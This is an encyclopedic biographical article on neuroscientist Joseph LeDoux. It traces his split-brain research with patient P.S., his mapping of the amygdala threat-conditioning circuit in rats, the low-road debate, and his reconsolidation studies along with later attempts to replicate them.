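# Joseph LeDoux: his career from split-brain research to the Emotional Brain Institute

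## How did a marketing student come to study split-brain patients, and what did he find?

Joseph LeDoux (born 1949) is an American neuroscientist who worked out, mostly in rats, how the brain learns that something is dangerous and triggers the body's response. He spent most of his career at New York University, where he is now professor emeritus, and has written several books on emotion and consciousness for general readers. His experiments helped make the amygdala, a small part of the brain, famous as the "fear centre". In *Joseph LeDoux*, a short autobiographical note, LeDoux (2024) acknowledges that he played a large role in shaping that idea and describes how he came to reject it. The thinking behind that rejection began before his rat experiments, in his doctoral research in the 1970s on split-brain patients, people in whom surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres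 joining the two halves of the brain, to treat epilepsy.

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and in people it handles much of perception, planning and speech. The areas beneath it are called subcortical, and two of them are central to LeDoux's later work. The thalamus, near the middle of the brain, passes signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex. The amygdala is a small group of cell clusters deep in each side of the brain, and an animal needs it to learn that a signal predicts harm. Researchers usually study that learning by threat conditioning, which most of the literature calls fear conditioning. An experimenter plays a tone, follows it with a shock, and repeats the pairing until the tone alone makes the animal freeze and raises its heart rate and blood pressure.

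Whether the freezing animal feels afraid is a separate question. In unconscious processing, a brain takes in information and acts on it without awareness, as when a driver brakes before noticing what ran into the road. A conscious feeling is an experience, and humans can report theirs. LeDoux has insisted on this difference for fifty years, and he first encountered it in a patient who could not report the reasons for his own actions.

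### From marketing to Stony Brook

LeDoux earned a business degree from Louisiana State University in 1971 and a master's in marketing there in 1974. He was interested in consumer protection and wrote to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner about applying Skinner's ideas to it. Skinner misread the letter and replied that he did not want his work used to make people buy things. LeDoux was delighted with the reply anyway. He tells the story in *Joseph LeDoux, the split brain and a traveling magic show*, a podcast interview with Huggett (2024).

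In the autumn of 1972, LeDoux signed up for a course called Learning and Motivation because it sounded useful to a marketer, he told Horgan (2026) in *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness*. It turned out to be about rat brains and memory. The teacher, Robert Thompson, was a physiological psychologist trying to find where the brain stores what it learns. LeDoux explained to Scarantino (2013) that Thompson planned to damage many brain areas and test the effects on many learning tasks. Any area that every task depended on would belong to a core system for learning and memory. LeDoux had not known that anyone could do this for a living. He worked in Thompson's lab in his spare time while finishing his thesis and was a co-author on several of the papers, which he attributes to Thompson's kindness.

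He then applied to twelve graduate programmes with almost no science background. Only Stony Brook, on Long Island, where Thompson knew someone, accepted him. LeDoux arrived in 1974 and was placed with a researcher who studied how marmosets play, though he had not come to study that. Another student was working on split-brain pigeons for Michael Gazzaniga. As a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology in the early 1960s, Gazzaniga had tested the first of the modern split-brain patients. LeDoux asked for an introduction to Gazzaniga.

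Gazzaniga disliked LeDoux's long hair but asked him for a proposal. LeDoux wrote two pages on split-brain monkeys. Earlier work had mostly followed sensory information at the back of the brain, and he wanted to know how "higher thoughts" might pass between the two prefrontal cortices, the areas behind the forehead. Gazzaniga liked the writing enough that, two weeks after LeDoux started graduate school, he asked him to revise Gazzaniga's book on the subject. The revision never got far, because Gazzaniga soon suggested he join the work on human patients instead.

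LeDoux's autobiographical note dates his doctorate to 1978, but the byline of a November 1977 paper already lists him as "PhD". Perhaps he finished in 1977 and the university conferred the degree in 1978, but his own accounts don't settle the question.

### Showing a picture to half a brain

The method depends on how the eyes connect to the brain. Each eye takes in both sides of a scene, but the nerve fibres send whatever lies to the left of the point a person is looking at to the right hemisphere, and whatever lies to the right to the left hemisphere. In most people the corpus callosum then shares the information between the hemispheres, but in a split-brain patient it cannot. An experimenter can therefore send a picture to the right hemisphere alone by asking the patient to stare at a dot and flashing the picture to the left of it. The flash has to be short, or the patient will look straight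 at the picture and both hemispheres will receive it.

Control of speech and movement is also divided between the hemispheres, though less cleanly. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. It also mainly controls the right hand, while the right hemisphere mainly controls the left. A patient who sees a spoon on his left typically cannot name it, but he can pick a spoon out of a pile with his left hand.

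Gazzaniga's new patients had undergone surgery at Dartmouth and lived mostly in Vermont and New Hampshire. Once a month he and LeDoux drove up for three or four nights, towing a camper trailer they had fitted out as a laboratory. They parked it at people's homes, ran tests during the day and argued about the results in a bar at night.

The most important patient was a right-handed boy known as P.S. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes his history. At about the age of two he had severe convulsions that started in the left temporal lobe. He then seems to have developed normally until he was ten, when the seizures came back and no treatment controlled them. In January 1976 surgeons cut his entire corpus callosum. Afterwards, like the other patients, P.S. could talk only from his left hemisphere. But he could read with both hemispheres, and his left hand could spell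 out answers in Scrabble letters, which no other split-brain patient could do.

The team could therefore question the half of the brain that cannot speak. The examiner said "Who blank?" aloud and flashed the missing words, "are you?", to the right hemisphere. P.S. spelled "Paul". He spelled "Liz", his girlfriend's name, for his favourite girl, and "Henry Wi Fozi" for his favourite person, an attempt at Henry Winkler, who played the Fonz on television. Asked what tomorrow was, he spelled "Sunday". He spelled "automobile race" for the job he would pick, but when he answered aloud, using his left hemisphere, he said he would be a draftsman. He could not name the flashed words on any of these trials, which is the evidence that his left hemisphere had not received them. LeDoux and his co-authors concluded that the right hemisphere had a sense of self, tastes and ambitions, and that P.S. was the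 first patient who clearly had two conscious minds.

### The claw and the shovel

The experiment that made the larger difference didn't require spelling. P.S. stared at a dot while two pictures appeared at once. His left hemisphere saw a chicken claw, shown on the right, and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene, shown on the left. He then looked at a set of cards, all visible to both hemispheres, and pointed to those that matched what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which goes with the claw, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which goes with snow.

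LeDoux and Gazzaniga then asked him why he had done that. The half of his brain that could answer had seen the claw but not the snow, and it could see that his left hand was on a shovel. P.S. said that he had seen a claw and so picked the chicken, and that "you need a shovel to clean up the chicken shed", although "I don't know" would have been an accurate answer about the shovel.

LeDoux does not always tell the story the same way. He gave Huggett the version above, which also appears in *The Integrated Mind*, his 1978 book with Gazzaniga. He told Scarantino that the chicken was on the screen and the claw was among the cards. The difference doesn't affect the logic of the experiment, which depends on the shovel.

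The same thing happened with commands. When the experimenters flashed "stand up" to the right hemisphere, P.S. stood, and when they asked him why, he said he had needed to stretch. He gave such explanations readily and didn't seem puzzled by his own behavior. Gazzaniga and LeDoux called these explanations interpretations. To account for them, they used the theory of cognitive dissonance, developed by Gazzaniga's friend, the social psychologist Leon Festinger. It holds that people find a mismatch between what they expect and what happens unpleasant, and try to get rid of it. On this account, P.S. felt uncomfortable when his body did something that "he" had not started, and giving a reason relieved the discomfort.

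Earlier split-brain studies had examined how the operation affected patients, but *The Integrated Mind*, which drew on LeDoux's dissertation, used the operation to study the mind in general. It argues that all brains produce behaviour through processes people are unaware of, and that people maintain a sense of being one person in charge by explaining that behaviour to themselves afterwards. LeDoux says Gazzaniga made the key observation behind this idea while LeDoux was running the test, and "probably had most of the ideas", although Gazzaniga has credited LeDoux with some of the big ones.

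### One patient and everyone else

That is a lot to conclude from one teenager with a long history of epilepsy. LeDoux and his coauthors acknowledged part of this problem in 1977, warning that P.S. showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, which may not be what normally exists there. LeDoux also told Horgan that perhaps neurological patients make up stories just to cope with their deficits. He answered this objection by saying "we concluded that we all do this", which restates the claim without defending it.

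Later research has also complicated the background. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review by twelve researchers in the field, point out that there have been only a few such patients and that surgeons did not cut the same fibres in all of them. Most of the patients cannot compare the shapes of two objects on opposite sides of the dot. Yet they can tell whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would join up, and they can report, with either hand or in words, that something appeared and where. So patients who once said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they saw something but could not identify it. In one patient, performance depended on the side of the picture and the kind of task, but not on whether he answered with his left hand, his right hand or his voice. This is a problem for any experiment that assumes the left hand's answers come only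 from the right hemisphere.

The hemispheres can also cue each other. A tiny movement of the eyes or face, which one hemisphere makes and the other can feel, may be enough to reveal where a picture was. Another patient named a number that only his right hemisphere had received by guessing aloud while his left hand pointed up or down. That could be two minds communicating, or one mind that knows the number but has trouble saying it. De Haan and his co-authors think the evidence does not yet show whether there is one conscious agent or two, and they take seriously the possibility of something in between.

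This weakens the 1977 claim about a second mind, at least as a settled result, but it does less damage to the idea of interpretation. P.S. gave a wrong reason for choosing the shovel whether he had two minds, and the one that spoke never knew the real reason, or a single mind that had lost the reason by the time he spoke. A more troublesome doubt is that the experimenters asked him for a reason. Being asked "Why did you do that?" puts pressure on a person to explain, and an obliging boy might have offered a plausible guess without believing it very firmly.

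The best evidence that the finding extends to healthy people comes from research outside the clinic. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) connect the split-brain result to research on "postdecision rationalization", the study of how ordinary people justify their choices after making them. Festinger's theory was not about patients either. P.S.'s own case offers some support, because the most unusual thing about him was his right hemisphere, while his explanations came from the left. That support is limited, since his early seizures began on the left, and LeDoux, Michel and Lau leave open whether disease had reorganised some of these patients' brains before surgery. There is decent reason to think that healthy people sometimes invent reasons for what they have done and believe them, but neither P.S. nor the work on rationalisation shows that they do it all the time or that consciousness largely consists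 of it.

### How the patient led to emotion

LeDoux had picked up an interest in emotion and motivation from Thompson, and he found a way to study them in the trailer. The 1977 paper describes two tests in which P.S. rated words that were shown to one hemisphere at a time. In the first, he rated sixteen words, including his own name and "car", by pointing to a number from 1 for "good" to 7 for "bad". His ratings were consistently worse when the right hemisphere had seen the word. About a month later he rated sixteen personal words on a five-point scale from "like very much" to "dislike very much". The two hemispheres gave the same rating for twelve of them. The only word they rated more than one step apart was "dope", which the right hemisphere rated three steps more favorably. P.S. had been hard to manage on the day of the first test but was calm on the day of the second. LeDoux and his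 colleagues wondered whether each hemisphere could somehow read the other's emotional state, though they had only two sessions to go on.

LeDoux gave Scarantino a more striking version in 2013. In that account, an emotional stimulus went to the right hemisphere, and the left hemisphere could not say what it was but could still rate it from good to bad. If so, the stimulus's emotional value had crossed between the hemispheres but its identity had not, and the brain must handle the two separately. The published tests do not show this. P.S. answered them by pointing, and the researchers took each rating as the opinion of whichever hemisphere had received the word, so the results do not require any crossing. The close match in the second test would fit a crossing, but the researchers offered a more ordinary explanation, that both hemispheres had lived through the same experiences. Still, the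 idea is not far-fetched. The operation leaves the subcortical structures intact, and De Haan and his colleagues list subcortical connections among the likely routes by which information still crosses.

Whatever the ratings proved, they led LeDoux to study emotion. He and Gazzaniga had been asking which actions people most need to explain afterwards, and emotional ones seemed the best candidates. For example, a person might snap at a partner without meaning to, then either apologise or defend it. Over drinks one night, Gazzaniga remarked that there was not much work on emotion, and LeDoux decided on the spot to make it his topic. He started by asking how the brain processes emotion separately from cognition, a question he has since called naïve.

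Gazzaniga taught LeDoux to start with a big question and worry about technique later. When LeDoux wanted to learn biochemistry, Gazzaniga told him he could always hire a biochemist. In an interview for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From an Outsider to a Champion for the Cognitive Neuroscience of Emotion* (2026), LeDoux said that Gazzaniga had treated him as a colleague when he knew nothing about brain research, and that without this he "would have gone nowhere".

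LeDoux and Gazzaniga moved to Cornell Medical College in New York, in the autumn of 1978 by LeDoux's recollection. About a year later, LeDoux told Gazzaniga that he wanted to work seriously on emotion, and Gazzaniga put him in touch with Donald Reis, a neurobiologist there. At the time, nobody had a good way to examine the inside of a living human brain in detail. Researchers could do this in rats, whose brains are laid out much like a person's below the cortex. LeDoux planned to study what rats do when they are in danger and find the brain circuits responsible. He did not think he could study what they feel.

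## How did he trace the path from a sound to a defensive response?

LeDoux started at Cornell Medical College as a postdoctoral researcher under the neurologist Fred Plum. He told Huggett that he got the job before Gazzaniga, whom Plum decided to hire at about the same time. Every morning LeDoux sat in while the residents presented their cases to Plum, and by his account a presenter left in tears every day.

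LeDoux then worked in Donald Reis's laboratory until 1989, when he left for New York University. In Reis's laboratory he learned anatomy, then physiology, then molecular biology, spending about a year on each and doing experiments that required it. Reis studied how the brain controls blood pressure, and this shaped what LeDoux measured. Several of LeDoux's 1983 papers compare rats with inherited high blood pressure to ordinary rats, and blood pressure then became one of his two main measures of a rat's response to threat, alongside freezing.

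### Why a tone and a shock

LeDoux modeled his approach on that of Eric Kandel, who had tried to study memory in the mammalian hippocampus in the late 1950s and found the circuitry too complicated. Kandel switched to *Aplysia*, a sea slug with far fewer neurons, and traced the signals from the animal's senses to its movements. LeDoux wanted to do the same in a mammal. He had learned from his split-brain research to ask how information gets from one part of the brain to another, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked what each area does.

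Threat conditioning suited that plan. The experimenter controls when the tone starts and stops, and the rat's responses are easy to measure, so, LeDoux told Huggett, "it's just a matter of connecting the dots in the brain". LeDoux (2022) says in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that he was "not particularly interested in fear" when he picked the method. He was also following advice from Harvey Karten, an anatomist who had told a graduate seminar to avoid crowded topics such as vision and the hippocampus. Psychologists knew a great deal about how animals learn that one event predicts another, but almost nobody knew how a mammal's brain does it.

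Few researchers worked on the topic, partly because funders did not think it belonged to neuroscience. After a couple of years and some papers, LeDoux applied for a grant to map the pathways of emotional behaviour in rats. He told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the reviewers turned him down on the grounds that neuroscientists don't study emotion. He then presented the work as research on learning and got his funding. In the 2022 article he says that the rejected proposal had already used Pavlovian conditioning, so he seems to have changed mainly the description. He still ended his book chapters with a section on emotional consciousness.

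LeDoux argued that his experiments could leave out feelings. Vision researchers were learning how the brain processes the colour red without first explaining what it is like to see red. He told Scarantino that he saw no reason why emotion researchers could not study how the brain detects a threat without first explaining how it produces the feeling of fear. He set this out in a chapter in 1984, the year his first important rat experiment appeared.

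### Starting at the far end

A sound passes from the ear through several stations in the brainstem and midbrain to the medial geniculate body, the auditory part of the thalamus, and then to the auditory cortex. To find out how much of this route a rat needs, an experimenter can damage one station at a time, on both sides of the brain, and then try to train the animal to respond to a tone. LeDoux started at the last station, the cortex, rather than at the ear, because a deaf rat would not respond.

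The rats without auditory cortex still learned. They froze when they heard the tone, and their blood pressure rose. LeDoux says many researchers found this hard to believe because they assumed that a sound had to pass through the cortex before it could mean anything to an animal. However, damage to either the auditory thalamus or the midbrain station below it stopped the learning, according to the teaching page *Identifying the Brain Structures Involved in Conditioned Fear*. LeDoux, Sakaguchi and Reis published the main findings in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 1984. If the learning requires the thalamus but not the cortex, the signal must leave the thalamus by another route.

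In 1986 LeDoux and three colleagues tested whether damage to the thalamus makes rats poor learners in general. They killed cells in the medial geniculate body and trained rats with sounds or with visual signals. Only the learning about sounds suffered, so the damage had cut off auditory information but left the ability to learn from a signal intact. A rat that has just had several shocks may startle at any noise, whether or not it has learned what the noise predicts. In 1988 Iwata and LeDoux therefore ran an experiment that separated the effects of pairing the tone with the shock from the effects that do not depend on the pairing.

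### Which exit mattered

To find the other exit, LeDoux used a technique he had learned in Karten's laboratory. Neurons take up a chemical tracer injected into their part of the brain and carry it along their axons, the fibres that transmit their signals. Slices of the brain then show where the axons end. When LeDoux injected the tracer into the auditory thalamus, it reached the auditory cortex, as expected, but also the amygdala, parts of the hypothalamus and the caudate nucleus, a structure better known for its role in movement.

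The slides showed connections but not whether the rats used them, so LeDoux next damaged each of these targets in turn and trained the rats again. He told Huggett that "the only one that had an effect was the amygdala".

The papers of the time show that the answer came gradually. The title of a short 1985 report places the crucial connection in the "posterior neostriatum and/or dorsal amygdala", the neostriatum being the larger structure that includes the caudate. The two regions touch, and fibres from the thalamus spread over both. Early experiments also often damaged tissue by passing a current through it, which destroys everything at the tip of the electrode, including axons that are only passing through on their way elsewhere. An effect attributed to amygdala damage might therefore have come from cutting those axons. In 1986 Iwata, LeDoux and colleagues addressed this problem by destroying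 the neurons that belong to the amygdala area itself, and the conditioned responses were still impaired.

By 1990 LeDoux's group had identified one cluster of cells, the lateral nucleus, as the entrance to the amygdala. LeDoux (2003) explains in *The Emotional Brain, Fear, and the Amygdala* that most of the amygdala's sensory input ends there and that damage to the nucleus interferes with conditioning. It receives signals about sounds from both the thalamus and the cortex.

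### From the amygdala to the body

The signal leaves the amygdala by passing from the lateral nucleus to the central nucleus, whose axons run to many places lower in the brain. In 1987 Iwata, Chida and LeDoux stimulated neurons in the central nucleus directly, without playing a tone. The hearts and blood vessels of awake rats responded much as they would to a tone that predicted shock, but those of anaesthetised rats did not.

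The 1988 experiment by LeDoux, Iwata, Cicchetti and Reis is perhaps the neatest of the series. They damaged different targets of the central nucleus in different rats. Rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus froze when they heard the tone, but their blood pressure barely rose. Rats with damage to the central grey, a region in the midbrain, froze less, but their blood pressure still rose. So neither response causes the other. The two share a path as far as the amygdala and then separate.

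That also makes "fear" an awkward name for what the experimenters measured. They would have concluded that a rat with a damaged hypothalamus was no longer afraid if they had recorded only its blood pressure, but that it was as afraid as ever if they had watched only for freezing.

### Other routes to the same place

Bruce Kapp had connected the amygdala with this kind of learning in rabbits by 1979, before LeDoux did, and others besides LeDoux helped work out the circuit. *Context, emotion, and the strategic pursuit of goals*, a review of the brain systems behind motivated behaviour, describes Kapp's experiment. A tone predicted a shock near the eye and a light predicted nothing. After a few pairings, the rabbit's heart slowed at the tone but changed little at the light. Damage to the central nucleus impaired the learning, and recordings showed that neurons there became more active at the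 signal that predicted the shock.

A frightening signal can slow a rabbit's heart but raise a rat's heart rate and blood pressure. The connections of the amygdala's central nucleus could account for both responses. In *The Role of the Amygdala in Fear and Anxiety* (1992), Michael Davis matched these connections to individual signs of fear. Fibres to the lateral hypothalamus appear to activate the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. Others run to a nucleus of the vagus nerve, which can slow the heart. Davis had come to the amygdala through the startle reflex, which is larger when a frightening signal is present. Michael Fanselow studied freezing as part of a rat's natural defence against predators.

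Four laboratories, studying different animals and different responses, ended up at the same small structure. Together their results are better evidence than any one of them could have produced, since a quirk of Reis's blood pressure recordings could hardly explain a rabbit's heartbeat or a rat's startle. Kapp's work with rabbits had shown that the central nucleus mattered, but not how a sound reached it. LeDoux's particular contribution was to trace that route. The field remained tiny. LeDoux remembers a neuroscience conference in the mid-1980s with hundreds of posters on the hippocampus and memory and three or four on the brain mechanisms of fear conditioning.

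### The low road and the high road

By the end of the 1980s, LeDoux had identified two routes by which a sound can reach the amygdala. The one he later named the low road runs there straight from the thalamus, while the high road runs from the thalamus through the cortex first. In his 1996 book *The Emotional Brain*, he wrote that a signal in a rat takes about 12 milliseconds to reach the amygdala by the low road and nearly twice as long by the high road. He argued that the low road is fast but carries only a rough version of the sound, and that the high road delivers a better one slightly later. An animal that reacts to the rough version will sometimes freeze unnecessarily, which is much less dangerous than failing to freeze when it should.

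The early experiments had not tested the two roads separately. Destroying the auditory cortex blocks only the high road, but destroying the auditory thalamus blocks both, because the cortex also receives sound through the thalamus. The cortical damage might also have been incomplete, leaving scraps of cortex that still received sound and could have supported the learning. Romanski and LeDoux (1992) removed that doubt in *Bilateral destruction of neocortical and perirhinal projection targets of the acoustic thalamus*. They destroyed the auditory areas on the side of the brain and the neighbouring perirhinal cortex, which also receives fibres from the auditory thalamus, and the rats still learned.

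Their other paper that year tested the low road. The part of the auditory thalamus that feeds the amygdala lies mostly to one side of the part that feeds the main auditory cortex, so researchers can damage the first and largely spare the second. Rats with damage to either the first part or the auditory cortex still learned that a simple tone predicts a shock, but rats with both kinds of damage did not. Either road is therefore enough for this kind of learning. *Emotion Circuits in the Brain* (LeDoux, 2000) gave the reference statement of this view, which became the standard one.

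In a review of the auditory cortex's role in emotional memory, Grosso and colleagues (2015) describe a 2006 challenge to Romanski and LeDoux's work from Boatman and Kim. Romanski and LeDoux had damaged the rats' brains before training them, so a rat with only one road left had to use it, whether or not a healthy rat would. Boatman and Kim trained rats with intact brains and then cut one road or the other. Cutting the low road severely reduced the memory but did not eliminate it, while cutting the high road abolished it. They concluded that an intact rat learns mainly through the cortex.

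The two results are compatible. The low road can support the learning without the cortex, and it seems to contribute even when the cortex is intact. But Boatman and Kim's experiment makes it hard to keep treating the low road as the main route and the cortex as optional.

A pure tone is also about the simplest sound there is. In *Stimulus generalization of fear responses*, Armony, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues (1997) tested how finely the low road can distinguish between tones. They trained rats without auditory cortex on one tone and then played them others. These rats did not respond to a wider range of tones than intact rats did, which suggests that the low road is less crude than it is reputed to be, at least for pitch. But research at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, described in *The neocortex is critical for learning and memory*, found that the cortex plays a key role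 when sounds are complex and natural, as most sounds outside a laboratory are.

### Do people have a low road?

The idea spread well beyond rat researchers. LeDoux says psychoanalysts liked it because it seemed to give them a concrete example of unconscious control of behaviour. The journalist Daniel Goleman wrote about the direct pathway in the *New York Times* in 1989 and later built part of his bestseller *Emotional Intelligence* on it. LeDoux's favourite illustration was a walker who jumps back from what looks like a snake on the path before realising that it is a stick. It is a good illustration, but it involves human vision, and the evidence came from rats listening to tones.

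For vision, the proposed low road runs from the eye to the superior colliculus in the midbrain, then to the pulvinar, a large region at the back of the thalamus, and on to the amygdala. Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs challenged this proposal in 2010. They argued that the pulvinar in primates works mainly with the cortex, and that there was little evidence that it serves as a separate route to the amygdala. They also saw no obvious need for a shortcut, because visual signals cross the cortex quickly and by many parallel paths. They suggested replacing the two-road model with a "many roads" model.

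They also had evidence from patients. When words flash by quickly, a person who has just spotted one target tends to miss the next, though less often if it is an unpleasant word. Two people with damage to the amygdala on both sides still showed this advantage for unpleasant words. They should have lost it if the low road gives threatening things priority for attention, so the result counts against that account of the low road's function. It doesn't show whether the fibres exist or whether they help trigger bodily responses, which LeDoux had measured in rats.

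Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues replied that Pessoa and Adolphs were returning to a view of emotion centred on the cortex, which the two denied. The more substantial reply comes from studies of people with blindsight, who have lost part of their visual cortex and report seeing nothing in the corresponding part of their visual field. LeDoux notes that threatening pictures shown there can still activate the amygdala and produce bodily responses. He also cites studies in which healthy people react to threatening pictures that appear too briefly for them to notice. These studies are weaker evidence that signals bypass the cortex, because the cortex can process a picture without the person being aware of it. Blindsight is harder to explain this way, but some signals from the thalamus reach other visual areas of the cortex without passing through the damaged part, and in the years after an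 injury the brain may strengthen connections that matter little in other people.

Brain scans have since made the existence of the fibres more plausible. *Brain scans map multiple "low road" fear pathways between the human thalamus and amygdala* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a study of 113 people, published in *NeuroImage*, that mapped several direct routes between the two structures. The connections involving the back of the thalamus, where the pulvinar lies, were the most consistent from person to person. Others were weaker or hard to detect reliably. This partly answers the anatomical part of the 2010 objection. But scanning a living person is much less direct than injecting a tracer into a rat, because researchers have to infer where the fibres run. The map also can't show how fast signals travel along the routes, or whether a frightened person depends on them.

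The closest human counterpart to LeDoux's experiments uses sound. In *An auditory "low road" for threat processing in humans*, researchers conditioned people to fear certain voices and varied how rapidly the loudness of each voice fluctuated. Only the rapidly fluctuating voices produced very early responses in the brain and the pupils. In people with a stronger direct connection from the right auditory thalamus to the right amygdala, that amygdala's responses to rapidly and slowly fluctuating threats also differed more. This is a correlation across people. Romanski and LeDoux could cut one pathway to see whether the other was enough, but nobody can do that in humans. The findings are consistent with a human low road for sound, though apparently one that responds much more to some threatening sounds than to others.

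## What did he do at New York University, from the laboratory to the Emotional Brain Institute?

LeDoux left Cornell in 1989 for New York University (NYU), where he was the first person the new Center for Neural Science hired from outside. NYU made him a full professor in 1991, Henry and Lucy Moses Professor of Science in 1996 and University Professor in 2005. He also held professorships in psychology, psychiatry and child psychiatry. His circuit experiments had shown how a sound reaches the amygdala. At NYU, his laboratory studied what changes in the amygdala when a rat learns, and whether an experimenter can reverse those changes.

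### Learning and extinction

Neurons signal to each other across junctions called synapses. Strong stimulation can make a synapse more effective for hours or longer, which is called long-term potentiation, and many neuroscientists suspected that the brain stores memories this way. Most of them studied it in the hippocampus, where it was hard to connect a change in the synapses with anything specific an animal had learned. Threat conditioning made that easier, because LeDoux's group knew which signal to look for and where. In 1997 Michael Rogan, Ursula Stäubli and LeDoux recorded the electrical response to a tone in the lateral nucleus of the amygdala while they trained rats. The response grew as the rats learned to freeze, and it changed in the same way as when the group had strengthened the pathway artificially. It did not grow in rats that received tones and shocks unpaired. This is good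 evidence that the synapses strengthen during learning, though a recording can't show that the strengthening stores the memory.

The laboratory also studied extinction, the weakening of a learned response when the animal hears the signal repeatedly without the shock. In 1993 Maria Morgan, Romanski and LeDoux damaged rats' medial prefrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex nearest the midline. The rats learned normally that a tone predicted a shock, but they kept freezing at the tone for much longer than undamaged rats after the shocks stopped.

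The original memory must survive extinction, because the faded response can return after a few weeks, after an unexpected shock or in a different room. The usual account is that the amygdala keeps the memory and the prefrontal cortex suppresses its effects. Exposure therapy, in which people face what frightens them until the reaction fades, works much like extinction, and relapse is common. The effects of a treatment that altered the memory itself might last longer.

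### Can a drug remove an old memory?

A new memory is fragile at first and becomes stable over the following hours. This process, called consolidation, requires neurons to make new proteins. The drug anisomycin blocks protein production, so a rat does not keep the memory if an experimenter infuses the drug into its amygdala shortly after training. According to the traditional theory, the drug should have no effect on a memory that has already become stable.

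A 1968 experiment had hinted that this was wrong. The review *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* describes how Misanin and colleagues taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then passed an electric current through the rats' brains. A day after training, the current disrupted the memory only if the experimenters had just played the noise again.

Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, returned to the question with a drug they could deliver to the amygdala alone. They trained rats with a tone and a shock, waited either 1 or 14 days, and then played the tone again as a reminder. Shortly afterwards they infused anisomycin into the lateral and basal nuclei of the amygdala. On later tests the rats behaved as if they had lost most of the memory. *The surprising subtleties of changing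 fear memory* notes that the loss took time to appear. The rats still responded to the tone four hours after the reminder, but their response was much weaker at 24 hours.

In the control groups, rats that received the drug without hearing the tone first kept their memory, so anisomycin had not simply damaged the amygdala. Rats that received it six hours after the reminder also kept their memory, which suggests that the vulnerable period is short. The experiment also worked after 14 days, so the drug probably had not just disrupted the end of the original consolidation. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux concluded that recalling a memory makes it changeable again and that the brain must store it again for it to last. This second storage is called reconsolidation.

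A rat that no longer freezes may have lost the memory or may just be unable to retrieve it. *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction*, a review of later experiments, notes that the response did not return with time or after a new shock following this treatment, whereas it does after extinction. This suggests that the original memory changed but doesn't prove it, since a lasting failure of retrieval would look much the same.

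According to Flora (2008), in *Anxiety on the Brain*, a profile in NYU's alumni magazine, Michel Gondry acknowledged that the paper had partly inspired his 2004 film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. In the film, a man pays to have a former girlfriend erased from his memory. LeDoux told Flora that his team had had "great success in the animal models" but that "the human work is very slow". One obstacle was that drugs like anisomycin are too toxic to give to patients for this purpose.

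### Extinction after a reminder

In 2009, Marie Monfils, LeDoux and two colleagues reported a method that needed no drug. They reasoned that if a reminder makes a memory changeable for a few hours, extinction training during those hours might rewrite it. They played rats the tone they had been trained to fear once, paused, and then gave ordinary extinction training. These rats did not freeze at the tone when tested a month later, after new shocks or in an unfamiliar place. Rats whose extinction training fell outside the six hours after the reminder started freezing again.

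Schiller, Monfils and colleagues (2010), in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, tried the method on people. Daniela Schiller was a postdoctoral researcher at NYU, and the senior author was Elizabeth Phelps, a psychologist who worked with LeDoux for many years to find out whether his findings in rats hold for humans. Volunteers watched coloured squares on a screen. One square came with a mild shock to the wrist on 38 per cent of its appearances, and another never did. The team measured how much more the volunteers sweated at the first square than at the second.

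The next day everyone had extinction training. Twenty people saw the shock square once as a reminder ten minutes before the training, 23 saw it six hours before, and 22 had no reminder. On the third day the response had returned in the six-hour and no-reminder groups but not in the ten-minute group. About a year later, 19 of the 65 came back and received four shocks without warning. The response returned in the 11 from the six-hour and no-reminder groups but not in the eight from the ten-minute group. In a second experiment, 18 people learned to expect a shock from two squares and were reminded of only one. Only the response to the other square returned.

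The paper appeared in *Nature* and drew much attention from clinicians. The treatment is cheap and safe, and it differs from ordinary extinction training mainly in having a ten-minute break after the first square. So small a difference is also a reason for caution, because nobody had expected such a break to matter so much. Schiller, Kanen and colleagues (2013) offered some support in *Extinction during reconsolidation of threat memory diminishes prefrontal cortex involvement*, reporting that extinction after a reminder seemed to bypass the prefrontal circuit that ordinary extinction relies on. This would be expected if the memory itself had changed and no longer needed suppressing.

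### Attempts to repeat the results

Other laboratories got mixed results. *Are fear memories erasable?* (Golkar, Bellander and colleagues, 2012) describes two studies by Merel Kindt and Marieke Soeter that used pictures of spiders, which are closer than coloured squares to what patients fear. The response came back despite the reminder. Golkar's group could not prevent its return either, but several other groups could. A 2016 meta-analysis pooled the studies to that date and found a small-to-moderate benefit in people but no significant benefit for threat memories in animals, even though the method came from research on rats. The larger effects also tended to come from the smaller studies.

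All these studies had changed the procedure in some way, so a defender of the original could blame the changes. Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium therefore set out to repeat the main conditions exactly in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans* (2020). They submitted their plan to the journal *Cortex*, which agreed in advance to publish the result whatever it was.

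The 2010 paper said the researchers excluded people who did not clearly learn or extinguish the response, and reported excluding about 8 per cent of participants. Under the published rules, the Leuven group would have had to exclude about three-quarters of its first 35 volunteers. McIntosh and Chambers (2020) describe what followed in *The three R's of scientific integrity*, an editorial in *Cortex*. The Leuven group stopped testing and asked for the original data, which arrived five months later. Schiller explained that the published figure covered only people who had completed all three days. The original team had excluded around half of everyone who enrolled, on "a judgment call after day 1 or 2 data became available". Schiller and Phelps tried to reconstruct the rules behind those decisions, and their best attempt was a list of 11 conditions that matched 93 per cent of cases.

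Using a version of that list, the Leuven group tested 246 people and kept 124, nearly three times as many as in the same two groups of the original. The response returned whether or not people had seen the reminder, if anything slightly more in those who had. A new set of shocks brought it back equally in both groups.

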